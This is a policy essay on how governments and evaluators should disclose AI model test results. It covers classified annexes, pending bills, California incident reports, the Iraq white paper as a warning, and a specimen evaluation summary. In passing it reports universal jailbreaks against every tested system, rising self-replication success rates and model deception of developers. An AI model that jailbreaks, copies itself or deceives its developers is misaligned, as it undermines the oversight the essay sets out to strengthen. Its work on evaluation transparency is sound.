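The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee writes a full report and sends it to the prime minister. The intelligence agencies ask for removals, and the committee can contest each one. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister can require the committee to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work. The committee must state in the published report that material has been left out.

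Unlike an annex, the asterisks show where in the argument the missing fact belongs, so readers can often judge how much depends on it. But readers can't tell from the asterisks whether the committee agreed with the removal, or whether three asterisks replace a number or a page.

The committee sometimes uses annexes as well, and did not publish the one to its report on Russia. A government can also delay disclosure by not clearing a report. The committee sent the Russia report to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019, but he did not clear it before the general election that December. It appeared on 21 July 2020, after Parliament had appointed a new committee. Unlike the American chambers, Parliament has no established procedure for overriding a prime minister's decision to withhold a passage.

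UK AISI is not an intelligence agency and doesn't appear to be within the remit of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. If it ran a secret cyber test with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, the committee could question GCHQ about its part but might have no right to UK AISI's files. The committee has complained for several years that ministers have not extended its remit to newer security teams in other departments.

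### The senators' letter of 3 August

In a letter dated 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the US administration for an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. They sent the letter to six officials, including the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce.

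The senators were partly reacting to the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. In their letter, the senators complained that officials had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". They also argued that the executive must keep Congress fully informed when it uses powers Congress has delegated, such as export controls.

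It asks nine questions. Officials could probably answer most of them without revealing anything about a test. They include:

- what process and standards officials use to decide that a model is a national security risk
- which laws allow them to restrict it
- which agencies are responsible
- whether independent experts can take part in the classified benchmarking
- how a company can contest a decision
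- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability.

The last question could need a classified annex if the answer depended on what a particular jailbreak could do, but a list of responsible agencies would hardly need one.

The senators' 30-day deadline passed in early September, and no answer appears to have become public. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported another letter on 6 October, in which two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the unpublished testing framework.

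Officials may have answered the senators' questions in a form that can't be discussed publicly. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) identifies Warner as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so few legislators have better access to classified information. Perhaps nobody had told him the answers, or perhaps he had heard some of them in private and wanted an unclassified version to use in public. Voters can't tell which, so they can't judge how well he is overseeing the programme.

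Concern about the administration's approach is bipartisan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes another letter, in which Republican Mike Rounds joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence.

### What the bills would tell legislators

The five senators wanted Congress to write a public framework into law. Three bills would require agencies to report to Congress on AI, but none clearly requires a public account of what government tests found.

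| Text | What legislators would receive | Who would receive it | Rule on open and secret parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H.R. 9363 | Yearly report on CAISI's budget, priorities and emerging AI capabilities | House Science and Senate Commerce committees | None |
| S. 2938 | A plan within 360 days, updated yearly, that summarises test outcomes | "Congress" | None |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Nothing specific on pre-release tests; one report on a scheme for sharing threat information | Intelligence committees, for the threat-sharing report | Unclassified, with an optional annex, for the threat-sharing report |

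H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give CAISI a basis in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Rep. Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously the same month. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more.

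The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted as the basis for its amendments, requires the yearly report to go to the two committees most likely to write law about CAISI. The report must cover new capabilities that could affect national security, including ones the director expects in the coming years, but it doesn't have to include evaluation results for any model. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to. None of the amendments the committee lists as adopted appears to change this.

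The text has no annex clause, which may or may not make the report more open. Officials could send the whole report unclassified, or they could classify all of it, since nothing requires an unclassified part. The usual formula has gaps, but it does rule out a completely secret report.

The bill would also exempt what companies tell CAISI from FOIA and forbid officials to make it public without the company's consent. This shouldn't stop a committee from asking for the information, because sending a document to Congress in confidence doesn't make it public, and FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. A more awkward restriction would bar any government from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. This clause is presumably meant for agencies, and Congress can change its own statutes, but a company could cite it when a committee proposed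 a rule based on the company's disclosures.

H.R. 9363 is more open than the executive order about which AI systems it covers. It would require officials to publish a definition that includes the systems' characteristics and capabilities. The order's threshold for a covered frontier model remains unpublished.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release the model.

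The tests would be classified. Developers would get a formal report on the risks in their own models, and Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight that "summarize[s] and analyze[s] outcomes from testing". One of the bill's stated purposes is to give Congress the evidence it needs to regulate, and it comes closer to doing so than the other two bills. But it doesn't name a committee to receive the plan or require an unclassified version. Because the plan would draw on classified results, all of it could easily be classified, and the public would then have to debate a licensing system without seeing the evidence for it.

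Warner's draft would also require testing before release. Developers would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA would not have to report the results to Congress.

The draft attaches its annex clause to a pilot scheme in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. The report on that scheme would go to the intelligence committees about three years after the scheme began. Under another clause, the director of national intelligence would report to the same committees, within 90 days of enactment, on how many software flaws AI systems are finding. The draft sets no rule about the form of that second report.

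Some of the draft's smaller provisions would be useful in a better reporting clause. The draft suggests "tear lines" for intelligence that the NSA shares with companies. A tear line separates the sensitive part of a document from a version that the recipient can pass on. The draft also lets outside researchers use the NSA's testing facility and restricts what they publish only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. A university team might therefore be able to publish a finding that the NSA never had to report to Congress.

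### California's incident reports

State legislators face a similar problem but have no classification system. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Before the office shares these reports or developers' confidential risk summaries with the legislature, it must weigh the risks to public safety, national security, trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity. The act never requires the office to share them, and it doesn't give a legislative committee a right to see a particular report.

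The act also doesn't say what legislators may do with a report once they have it. The reports are exempt from California's main public records law, but that exemption may not apply once the legislature has them, because the legislature answers records requests under a separate act. An official who is unsure whether the exemption still applies has a good reason to withhold the report. A short rule on where legislators may read the reports and what they may repeat could therefore lead to more disclosure.

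Transferring individual reports is optional, but from 1 January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests.

The yearly report may miss important events because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without injury, but only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and began during an evaluation. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that state laws don't cover the attack, and that the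 federal framework has no public standard for reporting incidents either. The first yearly report could therefore accurately show no incidents and still give legislators a badly mistaken picture of 2026.

### Four limits on an annex

Congress could keep the annex and restrict how agencies use it. An invented clause for a CAISI report might read:

> The Secretary shall publish the unclassified part of the report. That part shall state what the tests found, how confident the testers are, and what kind of information the annex contains. For each item in the annex, the Secretary shall give a reason for keeping it secret and a date or event that will end the secrecy. The Secretary shall send the annex to the committees responsible for science, commerce and intelligence.

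**The open part has to state the same main finding as the full report, with the same doubts.** The 2002 paper on Iraq did not do this, because it presented the conclusions with too much confidence. Officials will sometimes have a good reason to withhold even the conclusion, for instance if it would lead thieves to an unreleased model. They could then leave out the model's name, or publish the conclusion when the model goes on sale.

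The open part of a report should give a reason for each item in the classified annex. This would add little work, because officials already have to mark classified passages and record why they are secret. The open part could list an item as "instructions that led a model to exploit an unpatched flaw", and the annex could hold the fuller explanation if that is also sensitive. Legislators would know what to ask for, and an official couldn't move an embarrassing score into the annex without describing it as something else.

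The secrecy of a classified annex should expire sooner than the 10-year default. With each yearly report, officials could review the previous year's annex and release what no longer needs protection. They could keep an item secret by giving a new reason.

**The annex should go to the relevant committees.** Sending it only to the intelligence committees keeps it among people with secure rooms and experienced staff, and every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. But those committees don't write most AI law, and a relevant committee is easily left out. Warner's draft would send its report on whether the system for reporting software flaws can cope with AI to eight committees, but not to House Science, which approved the CAISI bill. A few cleared staff from each committee could read the annex in the intelligence committees' rooms, which would avoid making more copies.

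An agency could still put a misleading summary in the unclassified part, and members of Congress who noticed could not publicly explain what was wrong. GAO has auditors with security clearances who could compare the summary with the classified annex and publish a short opinion, much as METR did with Anthropic's redactions. A sentence such as "the annex contains no result that contradicts the published conclusion" would not disclose the results themselves. If GAO refused to sign such a statement, Congress could withhold part of the agency's budget until the agency corrected the summary.

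## What a public summary should say

An auditor who compares a public summary with a classified annex needs a standard for whether the two agree. One test is to imagine two readers with the same background, one who reads only the summary and one who reads the full report. The summary is faithful if both would reach the same view of how serious the finding is and how sure the authors are.

A faithful summary can leave out almost all of the method, the test items and the transcripts. Someone who has read only the summary may reasonably trust the finding less than someone who has seen the evidence, but both should agree on how confident the authors are. Even a faithful summary will be a poor guide to the model if the evaluation was poor.

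An agency could test a summary by giving it to ten cleared staff who had no part in the evaluation and the full report to ten others like them, then asking everyone how likely the model is to take over a weakly defended network and how confident the testers seem. If the people who read the summary are noticeably less worried, it has probably lost something important. Because answers will vary within each group, a test this small would reveal only large distortions.

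### Press statements and aggregate reports

People who write press statements pick facts that will get attention or make the publisher look good. When UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report came out in December 2025, the UK government issued a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and a list of questions and answers, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The factsheet lists building trust and drawing attention to UK AISI's technical work among the reasons for publishing. These are normal aims for a government, but they differ from giving readers an accurate view of the danger.

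News coverage can shift the emphasis too. The headline of CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* is accurate, but the article later reports, also accurately, that every system UK AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Someone who read only the headline would learn just the more comforting half of the finding.

Readers may learn nothing about a particular model from an aggregate report, even if it describes its combined results accurately. The report may also need its own summary, which could misrepresent it.

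### The Iraq estimate and its white paper

The October 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons made the US intelligence agencies look surer than they were in the classified estimate it summarized. Both texts were also badly wrong, since Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report has a section on the differences between the two texts, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* sets some of them side by side.

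The classified estimate said that Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical weapons and possibly as much as 500, but it began the sentence with "Although we have little specific information". The white paper dropped those words and gave the figure as "a few hundred metric tons", so the public could no longer see that the agencies had little to base it on. This was true even though the new wording could be defended as a fair paraphrase, since it kept the word "probably" and a few hundred lies between 100 and 500.

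In the other example, the classified estimate judged that Iraq was developing drones probably meant to deliver biological weapons. The US Air Force's director of intelligence disagreed in a footnote. The white paper omitted the footnote, and the committee pointed out that his agency had the main responsibility for analysing drone technology. President Bush cited the threat from Iraqi drones in a televised speech the same month.

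Smaller edits had a similar effect. In a passage on chemical agents, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" became "Baghdad has begun renewed production". Officials told the committee's staff that they had removed "we" for purely stylistic reasons, because the paper was supposed to represent the whole government. That may well be true, in which case the public got a misleading text without anyone intending to mislead them. A communications office could easily make the same edit to an AI evaluation, changing "we think the model cannot do this" to "the model cannot do this".

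Including a dissent doesn't help much if readers can't judge its weight. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* describes a dispute about aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought Iraq wanted for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Energy Department believed the tubes were for ordinary rockets. The white paper mentioned that "some" specialists took this view, but not that the Energy Department shared it, though its laboratories had the government's best knowledge of enrichment.

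John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's vice chairman, thought it highly significant that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards making Iraq look more dangerous. Anyone comparing a summary with the full report can check for the same pattern by listing every omission and rewording, and marking whether each makes the finding look more or less serious and more or less certain. If the edits were made only to save space, the marks should be mixed. If nearly all of them point the same way, the summary is suspect even when each edit is defensible. A developer summarising its own tests would be more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it.

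According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the committee's own report first appeared with several pages about the white paper blacked out because the CIA was still reviewing them. The committee had kept those pages from the CIA until publication so that the agency could not release its own version first.

### What the Frontier AI Trends Report combines

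The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had mainly shared its results with government and AI companies until it published the Trends Report, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models over two years, in areas including hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards and persuasion. AISI did not label models or companies in the report and withheld its methods for high-risk tasks.

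Many of the charts show the best score any model had achieved by a given date. For example, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. A legislator can learn from this how fast the best models are improving. But the best score so far can never fall, so these charts would not show a new model that did worse than an old one.

The findings on safeguards show what readers lose when a report doesn't name the systems tested. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested, so this finding applies to any company whose system was in the sample. UK AISI also compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the newer one's. A business choosing between suppliers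 would want to know which system took ten minutes and whether its developer has since fixed the safeguards. The Trends Report doesn't identify the system, so its developer doesn't have to answer for the result in public.

These two findings also show how a true sentence can mislead. A reader who saw only "Breaking the newer system took about 40 times as much effort" might conclude that safeguards now work. The Trends Report's executive summary avoids this by putting the 40-fold difference next to the finding that every system had vulnerabilities.

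The executive summary does less well on self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. It reports that success rates in UK AISI's tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that there is no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. Only the main text explains that the figures cover 11 of the 20 tasks in the test, that the tasks are simplified, and that current models are unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Someone who read only the executive summary would probably be more worried than someone who also read the main text.

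Anonymity in the Trends Report is also imperfect. Its charts place results by each model's initial release date, and those dates are public for leading models. Just before it compares the two unnamed systems, the report credits safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic with some of the progress, so a reader might guess who made the better-protected system. If readers guess wrong, a company mistaken for the maker of the weaker system would have to publish its own results to clear itself.

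### Four companies and one known incident

Anonymity hides even less in a report on incidents, such as the yearly one that California will require. Suppose a similar law covers only four companies, A, B, C and D, and newspapers have already described an incident at A. Readers are 90% sure that the incident was serious enough that A had to report it. They think there is a 5% chance, for each of the other three, that the company reported an incident the newspapers never covered.

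The yearly report then reveals how many companies reported an incident, but not which ones. Readers can combine this number with what they already believed, using Bayes' rule:

| Chance that the company reported an incident | Before the yearly report | If it counts one company | If it counts two companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| B, C and D, each | 5% | 0.6% | 34% |

If the report counts only one company, leaving out its name hides almost nothing. Readers will guess that it is A, and they will connect to A any new detail in the report, such as how long the company took to notice the problem.

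If the report gives a count of two companies, readers still know that A is almost certainly one of them. Anonymity protects the other, but it also raises the suspicion on each of the two companies that reported nothing from 5% to 34%. Insiders can infer more. For example, if B reported nothing, it can put the chance at about one half for each of C and D.

Anonymity works tolerably well only in a large industry. If there were 40 companies instead of four, readers with the same starting beliefs who saw a count of two would suspect each of the other 39 with a probability of only about 3%.

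Statistical offices often refuse to publish a figure that comes from fewer than three companies. Under that rule, legislators would see neither of the counts in this example. Officials could count incidents rather than companies, so that readers couldn't rule out that A had both, but legislators would then be unable to tell one careless company from a problem across the industry. A better rule would be to name the company when its incident is already public, and to publish the rest as a total over several years. Officials should also avoid promising companies anonymity when readers could identify them from the counts.

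### What the summary of one evaluation needs

Authors usually have less reason to withhold a model's name when their report covers only that model. The summary needs to include any fact whose omission would change a reader's view of how serious the finding is or how sure the authors are.

**The model and its version** come first because developers often change a model after testing it. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to disclose whether they tested the version they released and, if not, to estimate how the two versions differ in capability. **The dates** of the tests also matter because results can quickly become outdated, as UK AISI's figures for Mythos Preview did.

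**The tester and its access** matter most when the result is reassuring. A finding of no dangerous ability is weak evidence if the tester had two days with the public version, and much stronger if the tester had two months and could switch off the safeguards.

A public summary should say **whether the safeguards were on** during the test. A result with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a result with them off shows what somebody could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that a model sometimes scores lower without safeguards, perhaps because the extra training that stops it refusing requests can also make it less capable.

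A public summary should give the threshold used to judge the result and disclose whether the testers chose it before they saw the result. If they chose it afterward, they could have set it to fit the conclusion they wanted. If the threshold is secret, the authors can at least disclose whether the model was above or below it.

**Uncertainty** is partly statistical. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, its score could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better. The rest of the uncertainty is about whether the test resembles the real world. Confidence intervals don't include that, so the summary has to describe it in words.

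The summary should include dissent, as the Iraq case shows. It should give the number of dissenters, their expertise and their reasons, so that readers can tell a specialist's objection from a marginal doubt. It can leave out names, which also addresses much of the worry that staff will keep quiet if they expect their disagreements to be published.

The summary should describe what the developer has done about the finding, because that affects how urgent the finding is. If the developer has postponed the release, most readers can wait for news, but if it has done nothing, they may want to protect themselves. The summary should also state whether anyone has tested the developer's fix.

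Stating **the kind and amount of withheld material** helps readers rule out the possibility that a gap hides a bad result, as in the brewery example. A page count is crude but useful alongside a description such as "attack transcripts".

### Checking the list against published proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an outside auditor should report about a developer. STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, and the Canadian institute wrote for evaluators of all kinds. All three proposals are mainly about full reports, so comparing a list meant for summaries against them is a demanding test.

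| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and version | Yes | Not in their list of contents | Yes |
| Dates | Time between results and release | Conditions under which findings lapse | When the questions were written |
| Tester and access | Only graders and question writers | Yes, including any access the developer refused | Tester's relationship with the developer |
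| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Not in their list of contents | Only as one of the model's settings |
| Result against threshold | Yes | Overall conclusion | Result, without a threshold |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Level of assurance and reservations | Yes |
| Dissent | Yes | Company's objections, where appropriate | No |
| Action taken | Yes | Recommendations | No |
| Material withheld | Statement from a third party that has seen it | Exclusions and the reasons for them | Description of withheld datasets |

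Every item on the list has support in at least one of the proposals, though no proposal asks for the amount of withheld material. The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to explain what question the test was meant to answer and to disclose conflicts of interest, neither of which is on the list. The summary should include both, because they can fit into a single sentence and they affect how a reader should interpret the result.

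Other requirements can stay in the full report. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how closely human graders agreed with one another and how well human experts did on the same test. Outside experts need this information, but most other readers need it only if it weakens the conclusion. In that case, the authors can include it in the summary's discussion of uncertainty.

Brundage and colleagues would allow a much shorter public summary that gives only the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. That could be enough if readers already trusted the auditor, as many investors trust an established accounting firm. Most organisations that test AI models are too new to have earned that trust, so for now readers also need the result, the threshold and any dissent.

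There is little official guidance on what a public summary should say. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a joint network of governments that test AI models, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators on choosing, running and debugging automated tests, but it puts the interpretation of results out of scope and gives no advice on what to tell the public.

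### A specimen

This summary describes an invented evaluation:

> **Cyber evaluation of Model K, version 2.1 (1 June 2027)**
>
> The Northgate Institute tested whether Model K could take over a small company's network without human help. We tested the release version for ten days in May, with its safeguards off. The developer gave us full access and did not pay us.
>
> Model K succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. Before testing, we had decided to recommend extra safeguards if it succeeded more than 4 times. On similar networks, its success rate is probably between 15% and 52%. Our network had no active defenders, and we do not know how Model K would do against them. For this reason, one of our five assessors, a specialist in network defence, rates the danger lower than the others do.
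>
> The developer has added a filter, which we have not tested. We have withheld 14 of our report's 62 pages. They contain attack transcripts and an unpatched software flaw, but no further results.
>
> J. Holt, lead evaluator

Nothing here would help an attacker much, except the fact that Model K is worth trying. A careful reader can also see that the case for extra safeguards is not certain. The threshold of 4 in 20 (20%) lies inside the range of 15% to 52%, so Model K's true success rate could be below the threshold.

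The developer's press office could use the same facts to write, "Model K failed in 14 of 20 attempts to take over a small company's network, even with its safeguards off. We have since added a filter." A newspaper could write that Model K had taken over a company's network without human help and exceeded the testers' threshold by 50%. Every statement in both versions is true, but readers would not learn from either one how dangerous the institute considers the model.

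### When to publish, and who signs

If people can use a model only through the developer's service, the summary should usually be published on the day of release, because that is when customers decide whether to use the model and anyone can start testing it. Publishing earlier would give regulators and the public time to object, but it could also alert thieves to an unreleased model. If the developer plans to let everyone download the model, the summary should be published early enough before release for people to act on it.

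An unrepaired flaw is seldom a reason to delay the whole summary. The authors can list the flaw among the withheld material and describe it once the developer has fixed it. Some models stay inside the company for months or are never released, so a deadline tied only to the release date would allow their summaries to be delayed indefinitely. A fixed limit, such as six months after the tests end, would prevent this.

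A public summary should also state how much time passed between the test results and the model's release. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider test results before a developer released a model. Without this disclosure, readers of a summary published on release day can't tell whether the team had a month or an afternoon to consider the results.

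A summary goes out of date after publication. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it expires. For Model K, the institute could add: "These results no longer apply if the developer gives the model new tools or removes the filter." Someone has to notice when either change happens, and only the developer is sure to know.

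A named person should sign the summary after reading the full report and the summary's final wording. The white paper on Iraq shows why. It described Iraq as able to deliver biological weapons "potentially against the U.S. homeland", words that were not in the classified estimate. When Senate staff asked who had added them, neither the director of central intelligence nor the official who had overseen the estimate knew, according to the Los Angeles Times.

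Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. A signature could also help in AI because a lead auditor may be only a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. People are less likely to sign work they haven't checked if readers will hold them responsible for it.

The testers should sign the summary, even if someone else writes it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the developer could write the summary and the auditor could attest that it is fair. This saves the auditor time, but it lets the developer choose the emphasis, and an auditor may find it awkward to refuse to attest over tone. It would be safer for the testers to write the first draft and the developer to propose corrections. If they can't agree, an arbitrator could settle the dispute, as Brundage and colleagues propose for disagreements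 about redactions. At a government institute, the lead scientist should have final approval of the summary, and the press office can write its own statement.

### Alarm, advertising and false confidence

Some officials will worry that a summary like the one for Model K would frighten people. The UK government took the opposite view of its Trends Report, describing it in the factsheet as a way to cut through hype and misinformation, but offered no evidence that publishing had this effect. Still, people hear about dangerous AI models from newspapers and leaks whether or not officials publish anything, and a summary at least gives them the limits of the finding and the action taken. The worry is more reasonable when nobody outside government and the developer can act on the warning, and a short delay may then be justified.

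A developer can also use a frightening score as publicity. If it sells to security firms, it might gladly quote a respected institute's finding that its model "took over a company's network without human help." The testers can make this harder by reporting the result against a threshold instead of ranking the model against its rivals, and by contractually forbidding the developer to quote the score without the threshold. Customers then lose a comparison they might want. Withholding the summary wouldn't stop the boasting, because developers publish high scores of their own.

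False confidence is harder to prevent. A reader who sees an institute's name, a confidence interval and a signature may conclude that experts have the danger under control. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They think the best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. A summary should therefore say what the testers accepted without checking, for example: "We relied on the developer's description of its filter and did not check it."

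This sentence should appear next to the result, since many readers won't reach the last paragraph. Even then, some will remember only that the model passed. Instead of "passed", testers can write "we did not find this ability in ten days of testing", which is less satisfying to read but makes clear how long they looked.
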